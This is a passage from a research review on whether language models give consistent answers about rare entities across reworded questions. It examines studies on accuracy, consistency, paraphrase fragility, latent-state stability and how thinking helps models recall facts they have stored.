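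They again measured coherence as the average similarity of answer embeddings. They also counted how many of the five answers about each fact were correct, so we can estimate how consistent a model's answers are when one of them is correct. Mixtral-8x7B gave 5,149 correct answers. Comparing each of them with the four other answers about the same fact gives 20,596 comparisons, and the other answer was also correct in 16,354 of these (79%). The last column of the table gives this percentage for each model.

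| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Facts right under all 5 wordings | Facts right under 1 to 4 | Consistency given correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.7% | 53.2 | 621 | 868 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-70b | 15.7% | 81.4 | 607 | 701 | 0.82 |
| Smaug-72b | 13.9% | 54.5 | 566 | 623 | 0.82 |
| Phi3-mini | 5.0% | 43.5 | 156 | 337 | 0.74 |

The estimates are approximate, because the counts imply slightly higher accuracy than the paper reports, 18.7% instead of 16.7% for Mixtral. Still, although Llama2's coherence is 28 points higher than Mixtral's, its correct answers stay correct only slightly more often when a question is reworded. The difference in coherence must come mainly from wrong answers, which make up more than four fifths of the total, or from how the models phrase their answers. Lauriola and colleagues conclude that coherence is a property of the model and "not necessarily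 related to its performance".

Phi3-mini is about a third as accurate as Mixtral, yet its consistency given correctness is only about 6 points lower. Cohen's kappa, which makes some allowance for the difference in accuracy, is 0.72 for Phi3-mini and 0.75 for Mixtral. A model can evidently know very few facts and still give fairly stable answers about them. This fits the mirroring account but only weakly supports it, because the comparison is between models, not entities. Phi3-mini's few correct answers may mostly concern famous films. Lauriola and colleagues do not divide the counts by popularity, so the answers that change with wording could still be concentrated among rare films.

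### Changing consistency and accuracy by different amounts

A correlation cannot show whether making a model more accurate also makes it more consistent. Experiments that change the model or its input give better evidence, and they show that accuracy and consistency can change by very different amounts.

Lauriola and colleagues added five other wordings of the question to the prompt, but no new facts. Phi3-mini's coherence rose from 43.5 to 61.7, while its accuracy barely changed, from 5.0% to 5.1%. Mixtral's coherence rose from 53.2 to 81.2 and its accuracy from 16.7% to 20.3%.

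More stable correct answers account for part of Mixtral's change. With the longer prompt, the number of facts it got right under all five wordings rose from 621 to 1,059, and consistency given correctness rose from 0.79 to about 0.95. But the number of facts it never got right also rose, from 4,029 to 4,196. Each test question about a given fact came with the same five extra wordings, so the prompts shared much of their text, which alone could make the answers more alike.

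Hagström and colleagues had tested two other changes in 2023, making the model larger and letting it look up text. Their models completed short statements from a fixed list of answers. From the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to the 65-billion one, consistency rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75. Looking up text had a much larger effect. Atlas, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia before it answers, had a consistency of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.41 without the passages, and 0.74 and 0.80 with them. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since nobody had adapted Atlas to work without retrieval, but BERT-large, which has no retrieval, did about as badly as Atlas without the passages.

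Accuracy almost doubled with retrieval, while consistency rose by less than a quarter. With retrieval, the smallest Atlas model, at 330 million parameters, was slightly more accurate than LLaMA-65B with the original wording, and its answers agreed slightly more on average across wordings. Yet it got 42% of facts right under every wording, compared with 43% for LLaMA-65B.

Hagström and colleagues also gave Atlas the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, instead of letting it search again each time. Consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and the share of facts that the model got right under every wording rose from 42% to 48%, so at least part of the extra agreement came from additional correct answers. Accuracy stayed at 0.80, but the researchers measured it only with the original wording, so it could not reflect improvements under the others.

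When every wording came with the same passages about another subject, consistency instead fell to 0.61 and accuracy to 0.42. Identical context does not make answers agree if it doesn't help the model find the fact. Shared text is therefore less likely to explain all of Mixtral's improvement, although the extra wordings in the Mixtral experiment were relevant to the question.

### Consistency and popularity

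None of these experiments separates rare entities from popular ones. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, divided their results by popularity, but they studied repeated runs, not paraphrases. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to list all the facts it could about a starting entity, then did the same for each new entity in its answers until no new ones appeared. They repeated this process to get ten runs for each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 stock index. They kept the instructions the same and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

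They then grouped the entities by their number of Wikidata statements, with a separate group for unlisted entities. For Babylon, the overlap in exact names between runs rose from 0.22 for unlisted entities to 0.51 for the most popular quarter. When names with nearly the same meaning also counted as matches, the share that recurred in another run rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. The DAX 40 results rose from 50.1% for unlisted entities to 81.1% in the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78% in the most popular.

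These figures measure whether an entity appeared again, not whether the model gave the same answer about it. A run can miss an entity because the model never mentioned another entity that would have led to it. For example, one run produced seven facts about the "Celestial Bull", and eight of the other nine produced none. Even for Hammurabi, the Babylonian king who served as the starting point, the number of facts ranged from 14 to 40 across runs.

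Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the facts were true, and they note that they did not test prompt wording. Their study therefore supports neither account, but it suggests that the baseline of repeated answers to the same wording matters most for rare entities.

Other recent results cover only accuracy and fit the earlier pattern. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factuality of longer texts that models wrote about entities. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for the most popular group and 0.50 to 0.63 for the least popular. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski also measured precision, the share of a model's statements that they could confirm. Precision rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2, from 37% to 48%, but not for Llama 4 Scout.

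Studies of rewording often report only overall figures. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer, right or wrong, to every paraphrase of around 70% to 85% of benchmark questions on average.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

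In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues compared facts by how well the model answered related questions about the same answer. They also analyse question popularity. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts whose related questions it answered best and by 28.8% for those whose related questions it answered worst. Again, before the pressure, the model had given the same answer to each question every time it was asked. But resisting a misleading argument is a different task from recognising a reworded question, and a fact could be vulnerable to misleading arguments but not to rewording, or the reverse.

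### What a correlation over all answers can show

A positive correlation between accuracy and consistency means that agreement among a model's answers is a useful clue to their accuracy when the correct answer is unknown. Researchers can also use the correlation to find exceptions, such as the religion questions, on which a model repeats its errors. Neither use requires knowing why consistency is low for rare entities.

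The correlation is much less useful for choosing between the mirroring and fragility accounts, partly because it depends heavily on how often wrong answers match. In the invented group of rare facts under the mirroring account, overall agreement is 0.27 if wrong answers match 10% of the time and 0.67 if they match 60% of the time. Agreement in the popular group is 0.79, so the gap between the groups would be 0.52 or 0.12, even though the correct answers are equally stable in both cases.

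The kind of error models make seems to change with an entity's popularity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes errors that draw on the model's associations with the subject from errors that do not. Errors that draw on these associations made up 1% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers for the least viewed subjects and 14% for the most viewed. Errors that do not made up 94% and 34%. If one kind of error repeats more readily across wordings than the other, wrong answers will agree at different rates for rare and popular entities, which will affect how overall consistency changes with popularity.

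The relationship between accuracy and consistency also depends on what is compared. In PopQA-TP, the two are positively correlated across relations, but the more accurate of its two types of model is less consistent. Neither result can replace a comparison of rare and popular facts within one relation and one model. Counts of correct answers per fact, like those Lauriola and colleagues published, would be enough for a first comparison if they came with popularity scores.

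## Do correct answers about rare entities break more often when the question is reworded?

Correct answers often become wrong when someone rewords the question, in both recent and older models. It is much less clear whether this happens more often for rare entities. Most researchers who retest correct answers with reworded questions group the answers by relation or subject area, or not at all, so their evidence on rarity is indirect.

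### How many correct answers survive

The ParaRel test set, which Elazar and colleagues built in 2021, contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, or about nine per relation. They started with one pattern per relation from an earlier test set and added the correct ones from a set of automatically collected rewordings. They took more patterns from Wikipedia sentences and wrote others themselves. Annotators accepted 95.5% of the 156 paraphrases they checked. The models had to choose each missing answer from a list of possible answers for the relation, which is easier than answering freely.

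Three of the patterns concern the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman from Amsterdam. BERT-large gave Amsterdam when the pattern used "was born in", Madagascar when it used "is native to", and Luxembourg when it used "-born person".

Because of that one correct answer, Pauw's birthplace counts among the facts that the model got right at least once. All seven models were more consistent on these facts than on the rest, but this does not show how often a given correct answer stays correct when the question is reworded.

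Two other results from the same experiment come closer to answering this question: the share of facts a model got right with the original pattern, and the share it got right with every pattern. Since the original is one of the patterns, dividing the second share by the first gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct with every rewording.

| Model | Right with the original pattern | Right with at least one pattern | Right with every pattern | Correct answers that survived every rewording |
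|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 61% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 56.2% | 16.4% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% | 52% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 45.8% | 16.7% | 56% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 58.8% | 23.8% | 57% |

The last column is approximate because it divides averages over relations, and the test is harder for relations with more patterns. Still, about four in ten of BERT-large's correct answers failed under at least one other pattern. Less accurate models did not always have more fragile answers. ALBERT-base was less accurate than RoBERTa-base, but a larger share of its correct answers stayed correct under every pattern, though some of these may be default answers.

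Part of the loss seems to come from how models handle wording in general. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on sentences from three relations, with a penalty for giving different answers to rewordings of the same query. On 25 other relations, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under every rewording rose from 60% to 70%. Training on the same kind of sentences without the penalty raised it to 66%.

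Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, tracked individual correct answers in similar models. They started with simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and added a description of the subject, the answer or both. They put the description in its own clause in three versions, as in "Paris is a city and is the capital of ___", and directly beside the name in three others, as in "The city Paris is the capital of ___".

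RoBERTa completed 6,105 of the simple statements correctly. It got 80% of these right in all three versions with an extra clause, but only 54% in all three with the description beside the name. The figures for BERT were 79% and 51%. These versions add information, so they are not pure paraphrases, but the information should have helped, because Linzbach and colleagues chose the descriptions that made the correct answer most likely. They report results by type of relation, not by popularity.

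Newer models also lose correct answers when questions are reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased factual questions and mathematics problems. Total accuracy usually changed only modestly, but models often switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Failure rates were even higher among questions a model had answered correctly in the original wording.

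Low accuracy alone can produce the higher rate, even if correct answers are not especially fragile. Suppose that two wordings are equally accurate and that, for 23% of questions, one answer is right and the other wrong. Half of these questions, or 11.5% of the total, go from right to wrong. That is 29% of the correct answers if accuracy is 40%, and 14% if accuracy is 80%. Whenever accuracy is below 50%, the failure rate among correct answers will be higher than the mismatch rate over all questions.

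Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answer a question correctly under at least one paraphrase, and they suggest that the models have the knowledge but do not retrieve it consistently. Chance can explain some of these cases. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing the answer under each wording has a 52% chance of being right on at least one of seven wordings.

### Can a model's internal state show which answers will break?

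Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for signs of fragility inside the model. They built EpiStableBench, which contains 2,592 facts from 21 relations and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each item has an original question and several variants that paraphrase it, change its format, add context or translate it, for a total of 76,766 questions. Twenty people checked that the variants kept the same meaning and answer.

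The 16 models tested were from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each question once, with greedy decoding. Two other language models judged the factual answers, and three people settled any disagreements.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Shi and colleagues used these states to calculate a score called *latent state stability*:

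1. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins, and converted the states from different layers to a common form. They then averaged the states over all variants of one type, such as all paraphrases of an item.
2. A change of type, such as a translation, shifts the states of all items in a similar way. They estimated this shared shift from other items, as a combination of rotation, scaling and displacement, and removed it.
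3. They measured how far the corrected state was from the state for the original question. They divided this by the median distance between the states of two different items from the same relation or type of problem.
4. They took the median of the results over the types of variant and averaged it over the last quarter of the layers. The average is the item's drift, *D*.

latent state stability = 1/(1 + *D*)

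The score is 1 if the state does not move and 0.5 if it moves as far as the typical distance between two different items. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on facts was 0.41, which corresponds to a movement of about 1.5 times that distance. The score does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so a model can have a very stable state for a wrong answer.

To test whether the stability score predicts errors, Shi and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered correctly in the original wording. They set aside each type of variant in turn, calculated stability from the other types, and measured accuracy on the type they had set aside. Across all types, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 83.8% for high-stability items and 66.3% for low-stability items.

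These failure rates cover changes of format, context and language as well as paraphrases, and several model families lost a lot of accuracy when the language changed. For example, one model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network of the television series *Zoey 101*, but answered MTV when the question was in another language. A single correct answer to the original question was enough to include an item, so some of the failures may have followed lucky answers that did not recur.

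Shi and colleagues also calculated a stability score for each relation or type of mathematics problem. It measures whether the distances between the items in a group keep the same order when the type of question changes. The difference in later accuracy was even larger for groups, with 90.1% for high-scoring groups and 65.8% for low-scoring ones. Some kinds of question therefore seem much more fragile than others. This may explain part of the difference between high- and low-stability items, since they can come from different relations.

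Both scores add little to what can be predicted from a model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor that used only features of the output ranked a failure as riskier than a success 71.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Adding latent state stability raised this to 71.7%, and adding both scores raised it to 73.3%. For most practical purposes, asking the question again in other words would be simpler than computing the scores.

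Larger and more accurate models did not always have more stable states. Accuracy on facts rose from 82.5% to 86.6% between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, while average stability fell from 0.445 to 0.394. OLMo-2 showed a similar change between 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the Llama family, stability rose with every increase in size, but accuracy fell from 77.9% to 71.9% between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models.

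However, the ranking of models by stability depends heavily on technical choices. When Shi and colleagues used the original hidden states instead of the converted ones, the new ranking correlated only 0.47 with the first.

In another experiment, while a model processed a variant of a question, they replaced its hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, with the state from the original question. As a control, they used the state from a question about a different item in the same relation. When they replaced the state in layers 40% to 50% of the way through the model, the model gave the target answer in 38% of cases with the original question's state and 36% with the control. In the last quarter of the layers, the figures were 87% and 7%.

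The state at the last token therefore largely determines the answer by the late layers. This does not explain why the model fails on a reworded question, because the state may already contain the answer so close to the output, and copying the state would then copy the answer with it. The error could have arisen much earlier, for example when the model processed the subject's name.

### Changing the instructions or the answer options

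Other experiments keep the question the same and change the text around it. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 18,486 multiple-choice questions they generated from Wikidata. One question asks where Solomon Mikhoels was assassinated (the correct answer is Minsk). Each question came with nine versions of the instructions. Seven were neutral, such as a concise one and a conversational one. The other two named a wrong option, one as a hint and the other as the view of a supposed expert.

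The worst version of the instructions caused models to miss between 9% and 79% of the questions they had answered correctly with the basic instructions, depending on the model. These rates include misleading versions of the instructions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary rewording.

But neutral instructions could also have a large effect. Qwen2.5-14B was 36.9% accurate with the basic instructions and lost a net 26.5 percentage points with the concise ones, so at least 72% of its correct answers must have broken. Granite 3.3 8B gained 14.8 points with the concise instructions.

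The test's format may have caused some of these changes. Every question included "I don't know" as an option, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B usually chose it. A short instruction might make a model more likely to choose this option without affecting its ability to recall the fact. Similarly, Llama 3 8B lost 72% of its correct answers when a supposed expert contradicted it, but it switched to the expert's option in less than 1% of cases.

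Sampling settings also affected accuracy, by up to 15.7 points. Chetvergov and colleagues designed their test to compare subject areas, relations and kinds of instruction, and their research questions don't include popularity.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, kept the question the same and changed the answer options. They had 26 models answer each question freely, then turned each answer into 20 multiple-choice questions. Each of these contained the model's own answer, three similar alternatives and an "unsure" option. Consistency was the share of the 20 questions in which the model chose its first answer again. Choosing at random would give 20%.

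The table shows some of the results from prompts that included four example questions with answers. The "real questions" come from three existing test sets, and the "unanswerable questions" are about future events or invented people.

| Model | Accuracy on real questions | Consistency of correct answers | Consistency of wrong answers to real questions | Consistency of wrong answers to unanswerable questions |
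|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 85% | 57% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 92% | 75% | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60% | 85% | 62% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 67% | 42% | 35% |
| Gemma 2B | 27% | 46% | 27% | 28% |

In all five models, correct answers were more stable than wrong ones. But across the 26 models, those with more stable correct answers also tended to have more stable wrong answers (correlation 0.78). Choosing an answer from a list is easier than recalling it, so these scores may overstate how often correct answers would stay the same when an open question is reworded.

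On the unanswerable questions, whose subjects it had seen nothing about, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its first answer again at the rate expected by chance. When it answered real questions wrongly, it chose the same answer again 57% of the time. A model may have seen a little about rare entities, but its wrong answers about them may still be less stable than its wrong answers about famous ones.

A third of the real questions came from PopQA, which has popularity scores, but Zheng and colleagues pooled these questions with the others. Their results therefore do not show whether correct answers about rare entities were less stable.

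Even the choice of facts to follow up can depend on small details of the prompt. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) examined methods that sort questions into those a model can answer and those it cannot. They made small changes to prompts containing multiple-choice exam questions, such as different spacing or a typo. With Llama 3.1 70B, a method based on answer-token probabilities made the same decision for 97% of questions after a change in spacing, but the sets of questions it classified as unknown before and after the change overlapped by only 65%.

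The two percentages differ because the method classified few questions as unknown, so a few changed decisions made a large difference to that group. If a model knows few facts about rare entities, a few changed decisions could instead greatly alter the set of known facts, and therefore the measured consistency.

### Indirect evidence about rare entities

EpiStableBench draws its facts from five sources, including PopQA, but has no popularity scores of its own. Its facts also seem much easier than those in PopQA as a whole. OLMo-2-1B, one of the smallest models in the test, was 60% accurate on them and Qwen2.5-7B was 81% accurate, while GPT-3 was about 35% accurate on PopQA.

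A model can also guess some facts, such as the native language of the Dutch writer Aagje Deken, from the name. For the PopQA items, researchers could add the page views that Mallen and colleagues collected and compare rare and popular subjects within each relation.

Elazar and colleagues tested four versions of RoBERTa, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. By the same calculation as before, 25%, 18%, 17% and 47% of the models' correct answers, respectively, stayed correct under every rewording. A model trained on more text has probably seen the average fact more often, so the jump at 1 billion tokens is what we would expect if seeing a fact more often makes answers about it less sensitive to wording.

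There are other explanations. The three models with the least training were 11% to 22% accurate, which is worse than always giving the most common answer for each relation. Many of their correct answers were therefore probably guesses. These models had also seen less text overall and may have failed to understand some of the patterns. A popular model trained on billions of words can understand the question even when it has seen the subject only a few times.

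Experiments on *model editing*, which changes a model's answer about a chosen fact, provide a closer comparison because the researchers control which wording the model learns from. Shi and colleagues tested 1,998 edits on Llama 2 7B using ROME, a method that changes the model's weights for one fact at a time. The model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time in the wording used for the edit, but only 67.4% of the time when they paraphrased it. With GPT2-XL, the figures were 99.4% and 73.7%.

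Almost every edit succeeded in its own wording, so these drops approximate how often a correct answer fails when the question is reworded. They show that a model can learn to answer one wording of a question reliably and still miss about a third of paraphrases. The same might happen with a rare fact that appeared in only one form in training. However, these edits replace an existing answer with a false one, and a paraphrase may bring back the original answer. A rare fact learned in ordinary training often has no such well-established alternative.

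## Are rare facts missing, or stored but hard to reach?

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rare entity, it may never have encoded the fact, or it may have encoded it but failed to recall it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. If the fact is missing, the model can only be right by luck, but if the model recalls the fact unreliably, it may answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, as the fragility account predicts. The best available test suggests that recent models have encoded most of the rare facts it covers but often fail to recall them, though it does not yet show that rewording causes those failures.

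### Following one fact through WikiProfile

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduced WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten tasks for each fact. One fact is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The table shows the six main tasks for this fact.

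| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | A question about the bassist, worded much like the article | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, reworded | The same question in everyday language | Bobby Paterson |
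| Reverse question | A question about the band Paterson formed, worded much like the article | Love and Money |
| Reverse question, reworded | "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" | Love and Money |

The other four tasks repeat the direct and reverse questions with four answer options each.

A model attempts each task eight times, with some randomness in its answers. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, grades them. The score is the fraction of answers that are correct, after excluding those that are only partly right or don't address the question. The model passes a task if its score is above 0.5, which means at least five correct answers if none are excluded.

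A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the first two tasks, which resemble the text it learned from. It counts as *known* only if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. Suppose a model completes the article correctly seven times out of eight and passes both direct questions, but names the band only three times out of eight when asked the reworded reverse question. The fact then counts as encoded but not known.

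Calderon and colleagues also ran the tasks with *thinking*, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. If thinking let the model pass all four questions, they classified the fact as recalled with thinking. They always measured encoding without thinking, because a model might use the intermediate text to infer a fact it had never stored.

The context in the first two tasks could still help a model guess. For the band Love and Money, it includes the city, the year and the names of the three other members. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to select facts that would be hard to guess. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model tested, was given the same clues but passed at least one of the two tasks for only 14% of facts, which suggests that the clues rarely reveal the answer. Larger models may be better at using such clues, so their encoding rates could be somewhat too high.

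### What models encode and what they recall

The table gives results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

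The small models lack most of the facts. The strongest models have stored nearly all of them, and most of their remaining errors come from failing to recall a stored fact.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

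Multiplying these rates shows that Gemini-3-Pro encoded and recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had recalled encoded rare facts as often as encoded popular ones, the figure for rare facts would have been about 80%. The difference in recall therefore accounts for about 20 of the 24 percentage points between the two groups. The gap in recall was also much larger than the gap in encoding for nine of the other models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models.

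Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model passed each task or question for 96% of popular facts and 89% of rare ones, and the results were independent. It would pass all four questions for about 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones, close to Gemini-3-Pro's results. It would pass at least one of the two tasks for 99.8% and 98.8%. A 7-point difference on each task or question would thus produce a gap of about 22 points in recall but only 1 point in encoding. In practice, results for the same fact are related, so the exaggeration is probably smaller.

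The definitions alone do not explain the recall failures. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had encoded. Calderon and colleagues also tried pass marks other than 0.5, up to 0.99, and the strongest models still passed at least one encoding task for nearly every fact.

*Inside-Out* (2025) provides separate evidence that models can store facts they fail to produce. It compares a model's internal ranking of possible answers with the answers the model gives. For 7.2% of questions on average, the model ranked correct answers above all the wrong ones but was extremely unlikely to produce a correct one, even in 1,000 attempts.

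The high encoding rates may not apply to the most obscure entities. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from a Wikipedia article whose opening section has at least 50 words, and Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia mostly covers relatively prominent facts. A model could easily have stored nothing about someone whose name appears only in a local newspaper.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

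Thinking improves recall even of facts that don't require several steps of reasoning, such as the name of Love and Money's bassist. Among facts that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded, thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, narrowing the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5. With thinking, the model recalled rare facts almost as often as it recalled popular facts without thinking.

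Thinking produced a larger gain for rare facts partly because the model had failed to recall more of them directly. Of the encoded facts that Gemini-3-Pro did not recall directly, thinking recovered about 73% of the popular ones but only 55% of the rare ones.

Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps models find facts they have already stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not stored. With thinking, most of these models also gave correct answers more consistently over eight attempts, so the gains did not come only from trying a wider range of guesses.

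The Gemma3 models had no such training and wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to. For the three larger ones, this increased the number of questions they answered correctly at least once but reduced the number they answered correctly consistently. The gap between popular and rare facts narrowed in eight of the 13 models, none of them Gemma3 models.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why thinking helps by testing three models that can answer with thinking on or off. The tests used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, with up to 100 answers per question. With thinking on, all three models were more likely to give at least one correct answer, however many attempts they had.

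One reason is that a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. In experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length of the text matters even if its content is useless. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

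The content of the thinking also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the model's answer or the correct one. With thinking turned off, adding the remaining facts to the prompt recovered most of the improvement from thinking and worked much better than adding filler of similar length.

For example, without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When the prompt listed the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. When filler replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The facts about the other kings seem to have helped the model reach an answer it already stored, much as the article text does in WikiProfile.

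Wrong facts in a model's thinking can have the opposite effect. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were correct, but 32.2% were when at least one was wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Harder questions may lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with wrong facts were still less likely to end in a correct answer, though the difference was smaller.

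This may explain why thinking recovers a smaller share of rare facts. A model probably has fewer related facts to recall about an obscure band than about a famous one, and may get more of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues did not break down their results by popularity, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt explicitly tells them to think step by step. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall. Some of the facts that WikiProfile counts as unreachable even with thinking may therefore be reachable with better thinking.

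### Is rewording the problem?

The gap in recall shows that encoded facts are harder to reach when the entity is rare, which broadly supports the fragility account. But WikiProfile's four questions differ in direction as well as wording, and a reverse question has a different answer, so it is not a paraphrase.

Many recall failures come from reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The larger models failed only in the reverse direction for 40% to 50% of unknown facts, and in both directions for another 15% to 30%.

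Models have much less trouble with reverse questions when they can choose the answer from a list. For nine of the 13 models, reverse multiple-choice questions were easier than direct ones. The models can often recognise the link between the two names in either direction, even when they cannot produce the name that comes first in the article.

This difference may matter more for rare entities. The answer to a reverse question is often the subject of the article, so a model has to produce a name such as "Love and Money" instead of being given it in the question, which may be particularly hard when the name is obscure. Calderon and colleagues report the popularity gap only for all four questions combined, so reverse questions could account for much of it.

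They did check whether wording affected the results. For each model, with and without thinking, they compared article-like wording with everyday wording on direct questions, reverse questions and the multiple-choice version of each. None of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference, and they concluded that phrasing "is not a factor".

However, these tests compare only how many facts pass under each wording, so gains and losses can cancel out, as in this invented example with 100 facts.

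| | Right under wording B | Wrong under wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under wording A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong under wording A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 70 facts the model gets right under wording A, 10, or one in seven, fail under wording B. Comparing the totals doesn't show this, because 10 other facts go from wrong to right. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare paired results, would also show no difference. It tracks each fact, but it only compares how many got worse with how many got better.

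The 104 tests could also have missed a moderate difference in the totals. Calderon and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, because some differences will look significant by chance with enough comparisons. A result then needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant on its own. If they treated the two wordings as separate samples of 2,150 facts each, a pass rate of 70% would have to change by about 5.5 percentage points to reach that level.

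The result still provides some evidence that models can recall facts in words that differ from the original article's. Otherwise, the everyday wording should have caused clearly more failures. No large difference appeared, so gains must have roughly balanced any losses. But the tests do not compare rare and popular facts, so a small effect among rare facts could be missed in the total.

Counting the facts that pass under one wording but fail under the other would give a clearer answer. Calderon and colleagues already have eight answers to each question, so they could do this without running the models again. They could also use the eight answers to estimate how often facts switch between passing and failing by chance when the wording stays the same.

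### What counts as knowing a fact?

In the example with 100 facts, the model counts as knowing 80 if one correct answer is enough, but only 60 if it has to be right under both wordings. Its average success rate is 70%. The definition therefore changes both how much a model seems to know and how much that knowledge seems to depend on wording.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort facts into three categories by how a model's answers hold up across wordings. The model has *prompt-agnostic knowledge* of a fact if it answers correctly under every wording and *prompt-sensitive knowledge* if it answers correctly under only some. The fact is *unanswerable* if the model fails under every wording.

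Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 on ParaRel, the paraphrase set by Elazar and colleagues. The model got 34% of facts right with one randomly chosen wording and 55% with at least one of the wordings. For facts it got right at least once, it therefore answered correctly on an average of about 63% of the wordings. They did not separate these results by popularity.

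They also used an automatic search to reword each question to make the correct answer as likely as possible, with a penalty for changing the meaning. This raised the share to 71%. For GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the share rose from 9% with a random wording to 48% with the search.

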